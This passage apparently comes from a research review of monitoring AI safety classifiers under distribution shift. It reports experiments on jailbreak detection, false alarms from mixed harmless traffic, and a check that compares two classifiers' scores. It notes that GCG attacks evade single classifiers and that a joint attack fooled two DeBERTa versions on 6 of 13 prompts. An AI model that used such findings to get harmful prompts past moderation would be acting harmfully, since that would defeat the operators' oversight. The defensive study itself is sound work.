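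On the jailbreaks, reducing the embeddings to 32 principal components raised the share of correct sets from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But a set with both labels is always correct and gives the operator no information, and Leong did not measure how often the system abstained. The labelled prompts were also all harmless, while the new ones all counted as harmful, so no weighting of the labelled prompts can show how often a classifier misjudges harmful ones.

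### Attacks, new topics and single prompts

Ordinary variation in traffic can set off the monitor. When Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including general chat, code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the combined traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Operators therefore can't tell from an alarm whether the cause is an attack or a new group of users, and a successful attack may not trigger an alarm.

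*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) targets harm more directly by applying betting tests to a model's risk level instead of its input distribution.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review ways to recognise when a system has left the conditions it was designed for. The evidence can be a single input, such as a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for Europe, or a trend across many inputs. They also call for a plan that specifies how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and fix the cause. A batch alarm suits the slower parts of this plan, such as collecting new data or retraining, because the language model may already have answered dozens of harmful prompts by the time the alarm sounds.

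A check on each prompt can flag an attack before the model answers. Leong tested a check that compares two classifiers' scores and flags a prompt when the scores differ by more than they do on 95% of clean prompts. Of 49 GCG prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe, comparing its scores with Llama Guard's flagged 37, and comparing them with Text-Moderation's flagged 46. An attacker who knows both models can target them together. In a separate test on two versions of a larger DeBERTa, a joint attack fooled both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe.
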